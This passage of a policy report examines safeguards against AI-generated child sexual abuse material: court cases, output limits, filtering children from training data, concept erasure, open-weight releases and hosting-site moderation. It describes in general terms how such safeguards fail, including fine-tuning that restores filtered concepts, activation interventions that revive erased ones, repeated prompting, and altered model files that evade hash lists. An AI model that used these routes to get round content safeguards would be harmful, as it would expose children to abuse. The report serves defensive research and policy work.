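No court has ruled on these arguments in the West Virginia case. Apple first moved it to federal court, arguing that a company that reports CSAM is acting under a federal officer. Judge Robert Chambers rejected that argument on 7 July in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). He held that obeying a reporting law is not doing the government's work, and sent the case back to Mason County. Apple gave notice of an appeal, according to the West Virginia Attorney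 General's *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials*. In the Fourth Circuit, an appeal filed before the district court mails its order automatically stops the transfer, according to Justia's summary of *City of Martinsville v. Express Scripts, Inc* (2025). Judge Chambers had held back his order until 17 July, so the case has probably been on hold since then.

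Apple won a related case in California that same month. According to The Next Web's *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit* (2026), two survivors using the names Amy and Jessica had sued because images of their abuse still circulated on iCloud, and they relied on Apple's having built and announced a detection system. Judge Noël Wise permanently dismissed the claim under Section 230, a federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. She said that no law requires companies to look for CSAM and that lawmakers should fix the problem, as BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports. Her decision does not bind a West Virginia court, though Apple can raise the same defence there.

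In both cases the plaintiffs used the cancelled plan against Apple. They would have had less to use against a company that had never designed a scanner, so other companies may be reluctant to announce one before they are sure they will use it.

### Image Playground

Apple announced Image Playground in June 2024 and released it that December. Users could type a description or start from a photo of someone they knew, but the app made images only in animation and illustration styles, with a sketch style added later. According to the technology blog Gotechtor, Apple presented the lack of photorealism as a way to keep AI images distinguishable from photographs. Preventing CSAM does not seem to have been the stated reason.

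Even so, the limit ruled out some of the worst uses. Nobody could use the app's own model to turn a classmate's portrait into a convincing fake photograph for blackmail, or to make a picture that police might mistake for evidence of a real child in danger. But a drawing can still sexualise a child, and such drawings may be illegal in some countries, so the app also needed filters for sexual content.

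The model ran on the user's own device, so Apple received neither the prompts nor the pictures, whereas the provider of a closed model usually sees every request. Apple therefore could not watch for abuse on its servers and had to rely on limits on what the app could make.

Many users disliked the result because they found it less capable and more restricted than rival generators, Cult of Mac reports. In 2025, with iOS 26, Apple let users send requests from the app to OpenAI's ChatGPT, which had fewer restrictions than Apple's own model and could produce realistic pictures, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 26 brings new ChatGPT-powered styles to Genmoji and Image Playground*. The limit on Apple's model remained in place.

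In June 2026 Apple announced that its own model would make photorealistic images in iOS 27. MacRumors' *Apple Revamps Image Playground With Photorealistic Generation and New Editing Tools* (2026) reports that users can also edit existing photos and that every generated picture carries SynthID, a hidden watermark identifying it as AI-made. Engadget's *iOS 27 gets new AI photo editing tools* notes that Image Playground can depict several people from a user's photo library in one picture. The remaining limits depend partly on parents. Apple's *Create original images with Image Playground on Mac*, a guide for macOS 27, recommends realistic images for people aged 18 and over and explains how to block image creation through parental controls.

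The new model runs on Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple says it designed not to keep users' requests or let its staff read them. Apple has therefore loosened the restriction without gaining much ability to detect misuse. The watermark could save investigators time by showing that a picture is synthetic, if it survives editing, but it doesn't identify who made the picture.

### Limits on depicting people

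Google instead let developers who built products on Imagen, its image model, choose whether it would generate no people, adults only, or people of any age. Adults only was the default, and Google withheld the any-age option in some regions, including the European Union and the UK.

| Limit | What it helps prevent | What can still get through | Lawful uses lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn styles only | Fake photographs of real or invented children | Sexualised drawings | Realistic family pictures, advertising, product mock-ups |
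| No people | Nearly all depictions of children | Cases where the software fails to notice a person | Any picture with a person in it |
| Adults only | Most depictions of children | People whose age the software misjudges | Schoolbook illustrations, toy advertising, paediatric training material |
| People of any age | Nothing by itself | Whatever the other filters miss | None |

The strictest setting, which allows no people, is also the easiest to enforce because the software only has to recognise a human figure. An adults-only setting requires it to judge age, and telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old is no easier in a generated image than in the photographs that human moderators struggle to classify. A cautious company will therefore also block some pictures of young-looking adults. A shop that sells garden furniture can manage well enough without people in its images, but a publisher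 of children's books can hardly use the tool without the widest setting.

The company can enforce any of these limits without reporting users, because it doesn't have to decide whether anyone has done something wrong. Most people who ask for a picture of a child have an ordinary reason. If the tool refuses every such request, it treats the publisher and the would-be abuser the same, and nobody has to read their messages or close their accounts. A request for a picture of a child at a birthday party is not evidence of CSAM, so it triggers no duty to report. But a prompt that openly asks for sexual images of a child may reveal a crime or a child at risk.

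## Removing children from training data: what the tests show

An adults-only setting blocks pictures that the model could otherwise make. A developer can also choose the training data so that there is less to block. Much of the evidence on this approach comes from Stable Diffusion, whose early versions were trained on LAION-5B, the web-scale image collection that contained links to CSAM.

### LAION-5B and its cleaned version

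LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, published captions and links to pictures, not the pictures themselves. For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) checked the dataset with PhotoDNA, cryptographic hashes, classifiers and searches for similar images. These methods found many hundreds of instances of known CSAM, and new candidates that outside organisations later verified. Some of the material came from mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

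LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version in August 2024. It compared its records with 16.2 million hashes from the IWF and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with a further list from Thiel (LAION, 2024). It removed 2,236 links, about one in every 2.6 million in the dataset. These included the 1,008 that Stanford had identified, and most of the other removed links had probably stopped working.

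LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but the figure covers only material that its partners already knew about. The hashes were also cryptographic, so they would have missed a resized copy. To catch more, LAION removed about 65 million links to images whose captions looked suspicious and that its detector had scored above 0.95 out of 1 for sexual content. A stricter version of the dataset leaves out 176 million links, including most links to sexual images of any kind. LAION still concluded that filters alone can't guarantee protection, because the original dataset had already been filtered. It advises developers to get hash lists from expert organisations and check their data against them. Amazon is among the companies that have since scanned their training data for CSAM.

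Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on the old version. The Stanford report recommended that developers retire such models where feasible. Runway, which had worked on Stable Diffusion, removed an early version of the model from the hosting site Hugging Face in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The removal did not affect copies people had already downloaded, and a Thorn case study for the Partnership on AI (2024) found offenders still using altered versions of older models that November.

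### Combining concepts learned separately

A model trained on LAION-5B might have combined the collection's adult pornography with its ordinary pictures of children even if the collection had contained no CSAM. The Stanford report, which 404 Media quotes, considers the influence of the abuse images separately. It judged that they probably had some influence too, and warned that repeated copies could reinforce the likeness of particular victims. Removing known CSAM therefore still helps protect those victims.

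Kale and colleagues used harmless features to show that image models can combine concepts. They trained small models on photographs of celebrities, some with blonde hair and some wearing glasses, but none with both. The models could still generate images of blonde people wearing glasses.

They did so more often with more examples. With 4,000 pictures of blondes and 750 of people in glasses, about 0.1% of the outputs showed the combination. With 1,000 pictures of people in glasses, the share rose to 1.5%. A sharp threshold like this would make data cleaning easier, because a developer might only have to find enough pictures of children to stay below it, rather than every one.

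Those percentages describe what a model tends to produce when nobody is trying to elicit the combination. In a second test, the researchers did try to elicit it, using black hair instead of blonde. The model produced the combination about 27% of the time after training on 250 pictures of glasses, and 9% of the time after training on only 64. The second test is the better guide to abuse, because people who want the forbidden picture will also try to elicit it. Kale and colleagues conclude that partial cleaning may work, but that it would have to meet a high standard.

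To prevent a model from combining children with sexual content, a developer has to remove at least one of the two from the training data. Removing every picture of a person would remove both. Researchers tried this in 2022 with a model called GLIDE and could not get it to produce any people. But few customers would want a generator that can't make pictures of people.

Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 in late 2022. It used LAION's detector with a threshold of 0.1, which a model card on Microsoft's site describes as conservative, so the filter also discarded many pictures that were probably innocent. *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (Stability AI, 2022) says the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks the company loosened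 the filter and released version 2.1.

Some users had objected to the principle as well as the quality. According to The Decoder, Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, replied that no critic could explain why a company should publish a model trained on both sexual content and images of children. He also pointed out that users could put the sexual content back by fine-tuning, which may have reassured the critics but also meant that the filter would not stop anyone determined to undo it. Later studies found that the version 2 models could produce sexually explicit images even without fine-tuning.

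The other choice is to remove pictures of children. In 2024 the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended keeping them out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google were among the companies that pledged to follow their recommendations. At that point nobody had tested whether removing the pictures would work.

### Finding the children

The first thorough test was *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, published in December 2025. The researchers chose to filter out children because "child" is a narrower and clearer category than "sexually explicit conduct". They counted anyone under 18 as a child, in photographs or paintings, even if only part of the body was visible.

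The researchers began by comparing more than 20 automatic ways of finding such pictures. Some estimated age from faces, some asked an AI model about the picture, and others searched the caption for words. They tested these methods on two sets of hand-labelled images. One set had 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a carefully edited collection of web images, and the other had 2,000 from LAION-Face, a larger and messier collection in which every picture contains a face. The table gives the detector that found the most children in each category.

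| What the detector used | CC3M: children found | CC3M: false positive rate | LAION-Face: children found | LAION-Face: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Picture and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

Captions helped because they sometimes mentioned a child whom the image software had missed. But the highest-scoring detector also searched for words inside other words, so it counted "celebration" as a mention of a child because it contains "brat". Only about a third of the pictures it flagged in the CC3M test showed a child.

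This detector removed 27.2% of the images from the full CC3M collection. Only about 7% of the collection showed children, so roughly three-quarters of the discarded pictures showed none. At least 9,800 pictures of children remained. In LAION-Face, the same detector found only 87.3% of the children and left about 519,000 pictures of them. A slightly better detector was available for that collection, but running it on every picture would have taken an estimated 11,920 days and cost $23,400.

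These collections are small by commercial standards. If 7% of two billion pictures showed children, a detector that found 93.9% of them would miss about 8.5 million. A company with enough money could pay people to check the pictures, but according to the paper, no known automatic method comes close to finding all those that show children.

### What the filtered models could still make

Cretu and colleagues then trained image models from scratch, one on each full collection and one on its filtered version. They kept the design, the starting values and the order of the data the same, so that any difference would come from the filtering. Researchers can't legally test for CSAM directly, so the team prompted the models for a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute. Like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether they look like a child.

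A total of 1,135 people recruited online judged the results. They rated on a seven-point scale how confident they were that each picture showed a child wearing glasses, and estimated the child's age. A rating of at least "slightly confident" counted as a success.

To turn these ratings into a measure of security, the researchers borrowed an idea from cryptography. They treated misuse as a game in which a user wins by getting the forbidden picture, and asked how many attempts the user would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

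1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

The expression (1 − *r*)^*n* is the chance that every attempt fails. If, for example, *r* is 0.1, one attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success, and 29 attempts have a chance just over 95%. The study used 95% as its standard and reported the smallest number of attempts that reached it. For small values of *r* that number is about 3/*r*, so if a filter makes success ten times rarer, the user needs about ten times as many attempts, which is a weak deterrent when the software produces a picture in seconds.

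| Model | Attempts needed, CC3M | Attempts needed, LAION-Face | Average apparent age, CC3M | Average apparent age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, prompts written in advance | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, prompts improved automatically | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned | Baseline plus one | Same as baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

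With prompts written in advance, filtering lowered raters' confidence that the pictures showed a child in glasses by more than two points on the seven-point scale. But 12 attempts correspond to a success rate of more than one in five, so the filtered models could still depict children.

The change in age may matter more. After the researchers allowed for differences in style and quality, the children in the filtered models' pictures looked 6.5 to 7.9 years older than those in the unfiltered models' pictures. A 15-year-old is still legally a child, so this does not make an abusive picture legal. The older appearance could make the tool less attractive to someone looking for pictures of young children, and some US states punish offences involving younger children more severely. But it also moves the output towards the ages that are hardest for moderators and classifiers to judge.

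Most of this protection disappeared after brief fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children. The fine-tuned models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones, and the age gap shrank to about three years. This task was also easier than one an offender might attempt, because the researchers did not select pictures that showed glasses and relied on the model to add them.

Filtering made no measurable difference when the researchers taught the models to depict a particular child. They used the likenesses of three child actors who had become famous after the datasets were collected, so the models could not already have learned to depict them. Raters were about as confident of the child's identity in pictures from the filtered models as in those from the unfiltered ones. This result is less certain because only five people judged the pictures. All were from the research team's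 own circle, because the researchers thought it unethical to show the pictures to strangers. But the result concerns the best-documented harm, the alteration of real children's pictures.

A better detector would not solve the fine-tuning problem. To simulate a perfect filter, the researchers took a version of Stable Diffusion released before November 2022 and asked it for Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon that first appeared that month. None of their prompts produced it. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. The name contains the Spanish word for a small cat, which might have helped the model, so they repeated the test with the letters scrambled and got 85.

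The Pokémon test is also somewhat encouraging for providers of closed models, because the character never appeared until someone changed the weights. If a provider could remove children from its training data as completely, and did not let customers fine-tune the model, prompting alone might also fail to produce images of children. But Sprigatito is a single, very distinctive character that did not exist when the model was trained, whereas children appear in a large share of the world's pictures, often in the background or only in part.

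### Playgrounds and mothers

A company can set different output limits for different customers, as Google did for Imagen. But training data affects everyone who uses the model, including when they make pictures that have nothing to do with abuse.

Cretu and colleagues looked for such effects by asking for three subjects that often appear alongside children: a playground, a mother and a woman. The filtered LAION-Face model was much worse at producing a recognisable playground, probably because the filter had removed most of the examples. Every picture in that collection contains a face, and the faces in playgrounds are mostly children's. The CC3M model didn't have this problem, presumably because more than half of that collection's pictures contain no people, so enough empty playgrounds remained after filtering.

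The filtered models could still depict mothers, but they looked about nine years older in one case and more than 12 years older in the other. On LAION-Face, pictures of both mothers and women were also more likely to look like paintings than photographs. The researchers also noticed more mothers with head coverings but did not measure this. These changes probably occurred because the filter removed mothers photographed with young children and left a less typical selection.

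False positives caused only part of the problem. With a more precise detector, mothers generated by the LAION-Face model no longer looked significantly older, and its women no longer looked more like paintings. But the CC3M model now produced fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers. A larger dataset would probably make playgrounds easier to generate again, since more examples would remain after filtering, but it would not necessarily correct the selection of images of mothers.

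A developer could easily miss these changes. A standard measure of image quality, which compares a model's overall output with real pictures, barely changed in most of the tests. Stability AI learned that people were missing from version 2 mainly because users complained.

### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Sometimes a problem emerges only after training. The most reliable remedy is to remove the pictures that cause it and train again, but this is expensive, and the person who finds the problem may not be the developer. Concept erasure is a cheaper alternative. Most methods adjust a small part of the finished model so that a word such as "bicycle" no longer produces a picture of one, while other subjects stay the same. Some leave the weights unchanged and suppress the concept each time the model makes a picture.

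A model can stop producing bicycles and still have the information needed to draw them. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes between methods that steer a model away from a concept and methods that destroy its knowledge of it. An ordinary test, in which someone asks for the concept and checks that it does not appear, gives the same result in both cases.

Researchers have repeatedly found that models retain knowledge of concepts after attempts to erase them. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) examined many erasure methods and several categories of content, and concluded that earlier attempts had not truly erased the concepts. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tested leading methods with several kinds of input besides text and found them still vulnerable. It also cites work in which fine-tuning on a few examples brought erased concepts back.

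The most recent evidence, from November 2026, is more mixed. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied six erasure methods to 13 concepts, then tried to revive each concept by intervening in the model's internal activity, without retraining it. Bicycles returned in every test picture for four of the five methods the researchers could test on bicycles. Monet's style did not return with any of the six methods. Recovery was generally strongest for objects and nudity, and weak for most artistic styles and copyrighted characters.

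The interventions used information taken from the original model, before erasure, so some of what reappeared may have come from the test itself. Shi and colleagues do not rule this out. Some pictures showed only the texture or parts of the missing object. The results still count against relying on erasure for an open-weight model, because people who download it can change its internal workings and may have the original as well. They are less worrying for a closed model, whose users can't make such changes.

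Papers on new methods continue to report good results. *GrOCE* (2025), for example, found a good balance between removing a concept and preserving everything else in three image models. It tested this on 80 prompts about four cartoon characters, including Snoopy and Pikachu. Unlike a cartoon character, children as a group have no single name or fixed appearance, so success with Snoopy is weak evidence that the method could remove the concept of children.

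Kale and colleagues argue that CSAM calls for a stricter standard, exact unlearning, which requires the developer to show that the abuse images have no effect on anything the model produces. Retraining without the images meets that standard, but the model could still combine children with adult sexual content if both remained in the data.

### From small models to commercial ones

None of these experiments involved CSAM, and Cretu and colleagues could only afford to train models far smaller than the largest ones in use. Their results therefore support some conclusions about commercial systems much better than others.

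The argument for removing children from training data is that a model can't combine sexual content with children if it hasn't learned what children look like. The glasses experiment directly tested whether filtering prevents that learning. The filtered models still produced recognisable children, so the filter had failed to prevent it, regardless of what the models might have done with sexual content.

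The number of attempts is harder to apply to abuse images, which are more complex than portraits with glasses. The test pictures showed faces and clothed people, so they provide little evidence about bodies or poses. Abuse images might take more than 12 attempts to produce, in which case that figure would understate the protection. Some of the thousands of children left in the data probably also wore glasses, so the filtered models may have reproduced a combination from their training data instead of generating a new one. The experiment with blonde hair avoided that problem by excluding every overlapping picture, but it used only portraits of celebrities. Both experiments used glasses as a stand-in, and one less closely tied to faces would make the evidence stronger.

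The researchers expect filtering to protect larger models less, because filtering a bigger dataset leaves more pictures of children behind and better models combine concepts more easily. The fall from 12 attempts on CC3M to nine on LAION-Face fits this prediction. But LAION-Face also differs from CC3M in consisting entirely of pictures with faces, and the filter missed about twice the share of children in it. Two collections that differ in several ways can't establish a trend. A company that paid for much better detection might get a better result than either of these tests found.

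Outsiders can't easily find out whether any company has removed children from its training data. Developers usually describe their safeguards only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell from a pledge to separate children from sexual content how many pictures of children remained. Testers with full access could show that a filter is inadequate, but even they couldn't prove that it is sufficient, because no one can try every possible request.

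The provider of a closed model can combine the filter with detection. Twelve attempts might take an unobserved user a minute or two, but they give a provider that checks prompts and outputs 12 chances to notice misuse. A filter that seems weak by itself could therefore be useful alongside detection. Cretu and colleagues did not test this combination, which they list among the questions that still need research. It hardly applies to open-weight models, because users run them unobserved.

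## Open-weight models and the sites that host them

Customers of the software company Invoke can use its image generator on the company's servers or download an open-source version and run it themselves. By April 2025, Invoke had detected 3,302 prompts on its servers that sought sexually exploitative content about children and had sent NCMEC the same number of reports, according to *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025). The company had no figures for the downloaded version because those copies send no data back to Invoke.

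The developer of an open-weight model knows little about the people who run the model, so it has nobody to report. It can still restrict the model before release, but users are free to alter the model, and the developer can't detect misuse if the restriction fails. The developer also can't take back a release. If it later finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch.

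### How much developers' choices matter

In *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues studied whether a few open video models account for most sexual use, and whether their developers could have prevented it. They began with ten model families, each downloaded more than 10,000 times from the hosting site Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025. They then counted search results in six Reddit communities, three of them devoted to sexual content, and on Civitai, a site where people share image and video models. They also searched an archive of Civitai's models. They compared each family's share of the sexual results with its share of the other results.

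Two model families accounted for 86% of the results in the sexual Reddit communities, but only 40% in the others. On Civitai and the archive, one family from the Chinese company Alibaba made up 62% of the sexual models and 41% of the rest. The same family accounted for 94% of Civitai's sexual videos and 91% of the site's other videos, so much of the family's sexual use probably reflects its general popularity. The paper lists four families as disproportionately sexual, but only Alibaba's made up a larger share of sexual results than of other results on all three measures. Each of the other three did so on only one measure.

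The researchers did not search for CSAM or nonconsensual sexual images, because doing so would have been unlawful or unethical. They assumed that models often used for sexual content are also often used for abuse. That is plausible, but search results count posts and files rather than victims.

The paper's comparison of three generations of the image generator Stable Diffusion is more informative about developers' choices. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2, but apparently not for version 1 or for SDXL, which it released in July 2023. The table shows the number of altered versions of each generation that Civitai hosted. The last two columns are calculated from the ratios in the paper.

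| Generation | Altered models tagged as sexual | Other altered models | Sexual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 37,075 | About 75,700 | 33% |
| Version 2 | 186 | About 930 | 17% |
| SDXL | 19,015 | About 27,600 | 41% |

Version 2 had about 200 times fewer sexual models than version 1 and about 80 times fewer models of every other kind, so most of the fall came from people abandoning version 2 altogether. The filter was partly responsible for that too, because it had removed many ordinary pictures of people and because some users wanted sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in design or taste may also have played a part. The halving of the sexual share is the better estimate of the filter's effect beyond making the model unpopular.

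This result also suggests that developers who filter their data may lose users to those who don't. Stability AI appears to have reversed its filtering policy within a year.

### What developers say they do before release

Kamachee and colleagues also read what the developers of the ten video families had published about preventing sexual misuse, and wrote to all of them, but received only one brief reply. Two of the ten said they had filtered sexual content from their training data. Alibaba said this in a single sentence, and CogVideoX's developers said it in their reply, without describing the method. CogVideoX's developers also said they had tested for sexual content, and Nvidia described red-teaming its Cosmos models for sexual content and CSAM. Five of the ten licences prohibit intimate images made without consent, but developers can hardly enforce a licence against people they can't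 identify.

None of the ten reported training a finished model to suppress sexual content or testing what it could make after fine-tuning. The second omission is serious because altered versions account for much of the misuse. Testing only the original model may produce reassuring results about a version that few abusers will use.

None of them reported releasing a model in stages, either. A developer can first offer a model through its own servers, watch how people try to misuse it, fix what it can and publish the weights later. This would give the developer a chance to detect misuse, which it can't do after publishing the weights. Kamachee and colleagues note that small companies and academic groups may struggle to afford such a trial.

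Alibaba's filter evidently did not stop people from using its models to make sexual content. Without more detail, nobody outside the company can tell whether the filter missed too much sexual material or users added it back by fine-tuning.

Developers of closed models often disclose no more than open-weight developers do. Kale and colleagues checked the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators and found that only OpenAI's two Sora video models had documents reporting tests for CSAM. The documents for the four open-weight image models in the sample reported no tests concerning children or explicit content. Five other products, including Midjourney, had no such document. A company may do more than it publishes, but customers and regulators cannot take unpublished work into account.

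### Detection at the hosting sites

Unlike the original developer, the operator of a hosting site knows who uploaded an altered model, what they called it and which sample pictures they attached. It can therefore detect and report people who supply abusive models, though it can't monitor those who download them.

Civitai's software and moderators check the names, tags and sample pictures of uploaded models for signs of children. Users can also report a model, but must provide evidence that it produced the offending content. Once moderators confirm a report, they remove the model and add its hash to a list used to block further uploads. A daily check looks for other copies already on the site. By April 2025 Civitai had removed 258 models built to produce AI-generated CSAM and blocked 380 attempts to upload one, according to Portnoff and Simpson. Invoke uses a similar list compiled by Thorn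 and has never found a match on its own servers.

These lists catch only exact copies. A model file consists of numbers, often billions of them, and changing any one of them gives the file a completely different cryptographic hash, even if the model behaves as before. Invoke may have found no matches because nobody tried to upload a listed model, or because the copies had been altered. Civitai's 380 blocked uploads also don't show how many altered copies got through.

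Perceptual hashing can identify known abusive photographs by their visual patterns, but a model has no visual pattern to record. Testing directly whether a model can produce CSAM would mean asking it to generate some, which is illegal in the United States. Kale and colleagues discuss comparing a suspicious model with the one it came from, but the investigator first has to know which model that was. The method is also largely untested on the small add-on files that offenders commonly use. Compiling a list of abusive models can require visits to dark-web sites dedicated to child abuse, which carries legal and psychological risks.

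Civitai also had no system for testing what a model could produce before hosting it. It relied on the labels and on user reports, which usually come after others have had a chance to download the file. The company said it had tried running models on a set of prompts and checking the results automatically, but lacked the hardware to do this for every upload.

Civitai has more control over models that people run on its own servers, because it can check prompts and outputs as the provider of a closed model would. It allows some models to be used only this way. It counted 338,292 prompts for exploitative content about children. Its reviewers confirmed 191 outputs as AI-generated CSAM and reported them to NCMEC. By Civitai's own account, the software that scans outputs was right only 75% to 80% of the time, so it probably missed some CSAM.

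When one site tightens its rules, people can move the files to another. In May 2025, after new regulation and pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that reproduce the likeness of real people. Users then copied more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, according to reporting by 404 Media that Kamachee and colleagues cite. Some depicted celebrities as they looked when they were minors. Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content that involves minors or is made without consent, but some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite requests to remove them.

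More recent checks suggest that enforcement is still weak. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI Forensics, a European watchdog, found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman on request, and that only 3% of tools had any moderation. The nine-tool test was small and concerned adults, but a tool that undresses a woman may well do the same to a teenager. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site also hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. That article is concerned with cyberattacks, so the figure is weak evidence about image models, but it does show that a site can leave files online even when their labels indicate missing safeguards.

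### The Safety by Design commitments

In April 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human published a common set of expectations for companies that develop or host generative AI. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) applies to open and closed models alike, and divides the work into three stages:

- **Develop:** remove CSAM from training data and report it, keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual content, test models for abusive capabilities, and make AI-generated pictures identifiable.
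- **Deploy:** release or host a model only after assessing it for child safety, and protect the finished service against abuse.
- **Maintain:** remove abusive models and "nudifying" services, keep safeguards up to date, and continue to look for CSAM on the company's platforms.

Eleven companies made the commitments and agreed to publish their progress: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Hugging Face helped write the 2024 paper but is not on the list in Thorn (2025).

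The first annual report, by Portnoff and Simpson, covers April 2024 to April 2025. It identifies unfinished work at four companies, all of which had agreed to let Thorn compare their answers with their promises.

| Company | What it said it had done | What it had not yet done |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | Checked prompts and outputs on its servers; blocked exact copies of banned models | Test models before hosting them; compare pictures on the site with outside lists of known CSAM |
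| Invoke | Monitored prompts on its servers; blocked models on Thorn's list | Check uploaded and generated pictures; give users of the downloaded version a way to report abusive models |
| Metaphysic, which makes video for film studios | Had people review all its data and output | Test its models regularly for abusive capabilities |
| Mistral AI | Filtered nudity from its training data | Build deterrents into its open models; stop customers from fine-tuning its models for abuse; check the safeguards of its image supplier |

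The larger companies are missing from this table, but that doesn't mean they had finished the work. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI only provided links to their own reports. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI described their safeguards, but Portnoff and Simpson published no list of gaps for them. The four companies that look worst may look that way because they were the most open.

All the information came from the companies, and Thorn did not audit it. Thorn also has a commercial interest, because it supplies detection software to some participants, including OpenAI. The failures that companies admit in the report are therefore more useful evidence than the successes they claim, since a company has little reason to invent a failure. The counts are also hard to interpret, because a figure such as Civitai's hundreds of thousands of abusive prompts may reflect heavy misuse, broad detection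 rules or a few persistent users.

Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the year, concludes that companies must give open-weight models the same safeguards as closed ones, including clean training data and documented testing. It found almost no use of marks that identify AI-generated content in open-source releases. It also calls hosting sites and search engines "untapped chokepoints", because they do not consistently assess models or remove abusive tools from their results.

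### Making a model resist fine-tuning

Restrictions on an open-weight model would last longer if users could not easily train them away. To try to prevent this, some researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on a forbidden subject, as a user might, and measure how well it learns. They then adjust the original so that later attempts to teach it the subject go more slowly or ruin the model. Ideally, an artist could still teach the model a new style.

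Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method under which image models resisted up to 2,500 steps (small adjustments to the weights) of fine-tuning on sexual images and could still learn from harmless ones. This is encouraging compared with ordinary filtering, which lost most of its effect after brief fine-tuning in the tests on removing children from training data. But the result covers only the attack the researchers tried, and someone with more time or another method might succeed.

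Methods like this are particularly hard to apply to CSAM because they often need examples of what they are meant to block, and developers can't normally train on CSAM, even to prevent it. They could instead use lawful adult pornography and try to block all sexual content. But that would also prevent lawful adult uses, and the reaction to Stable Diffusion 2 showed that customers may go elsewhere.

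A narrower defence would let a user teach the model about children or about adult sexual content, but not both. Kale and colleagues describe this approach as largely unexplored. They also find few defences against the small add-on files, since most research addresses retraining of the whole model. They rank resistance to fine-tuning among the most urgent problems because most models built to produce CSAM derive from open-source ones.

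### The case for and against open release

Releasing models openly benefits child safety as well as business. Researchers tested concept filtering and erasure by retraining image models and examining their internal workings, which outsiders usually can't do with a closed model. Open models also reduce the power of a few companies to decide who may use the technology and for what. People who run a model at home don't have to let a company inspect their pictures, an advantage many of Apple's critics would recognise.

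The same privacy also protects abusers. The developer can't respond to a new form of misuse the way the provider of a closed model could, and as fine-tuning improves, people can do more with the weights the developer has already published.

Some people argue that safeguards on new models achieve little because unsafe ones are already available. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, describe nearly 200 "nudifying" programs built on open face-swapping models that have existed since 2017. Nobody can recall that software, but Kamachee and colleagues argue that making a tool harder to find or use still reduces harm. They cite evidence that removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales of films and other works by 11% to 14%.

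The comparison with piracy is only partly convincing. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but CSAM has no lawful substitute, so people seeking it may search harder. Safeguards are more likely to deter a teenager who would fake a nude picture of a classmate on impulse but wouldn't learn to alter a model. Many people who make such images are minors with little technical skill, according to Kamachee and colleagues, so even imperfect safeguards could spare many victims.

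The argument that existing models leave little point in safeguarding new ones also depends on the old tools being good enough for abusers. Tools from before 2022 usually took more skill or gave less realistic results, and the sharp rise in AI-generated abuse videos that the IWF reported came as video models improved. A safeguard on a new model can't remove older ones, but it can keep some abusers from using the latest improvements.

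Kamachee and colleagues want developers to filter training data, test models under fine-tuning and explain what they did, and they want hosting sites to look for abusive models before someone complains. They do not call for a ban on open release. An Arkansas law of April 2025 goes further, letting the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone used to make a prohibited deepfake if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards". For an open-weight model, a court would have to judge the safeguards that existed on the day of release, and most developers have published too little for anyone to do so.

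## Amazon's million reports from training data

A developer that finds CSAM in its training data has to remove it and, under US law, report it. Amazon has sent far more of these reports than any other company. Before training its foundation models, the general-purpose models it builds other products on, it compared billions of items from the public web with hashes of known CSAM. Amazon says it removed 1,098,047 matches in 2025 and reported them all to NCMEC. It used this detection method as a restriction, to keep abuse images from influencing what its models could make.

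Outsiders misread Amazon's reports twice. For six months, newspapers and politicians took them as evidence of a flood of AI-generated images. The reports then appeared to concern photographs of real victims. Amazon eventually had people review the images and found that almost none were CSAM.

### How the scan produced a million reports

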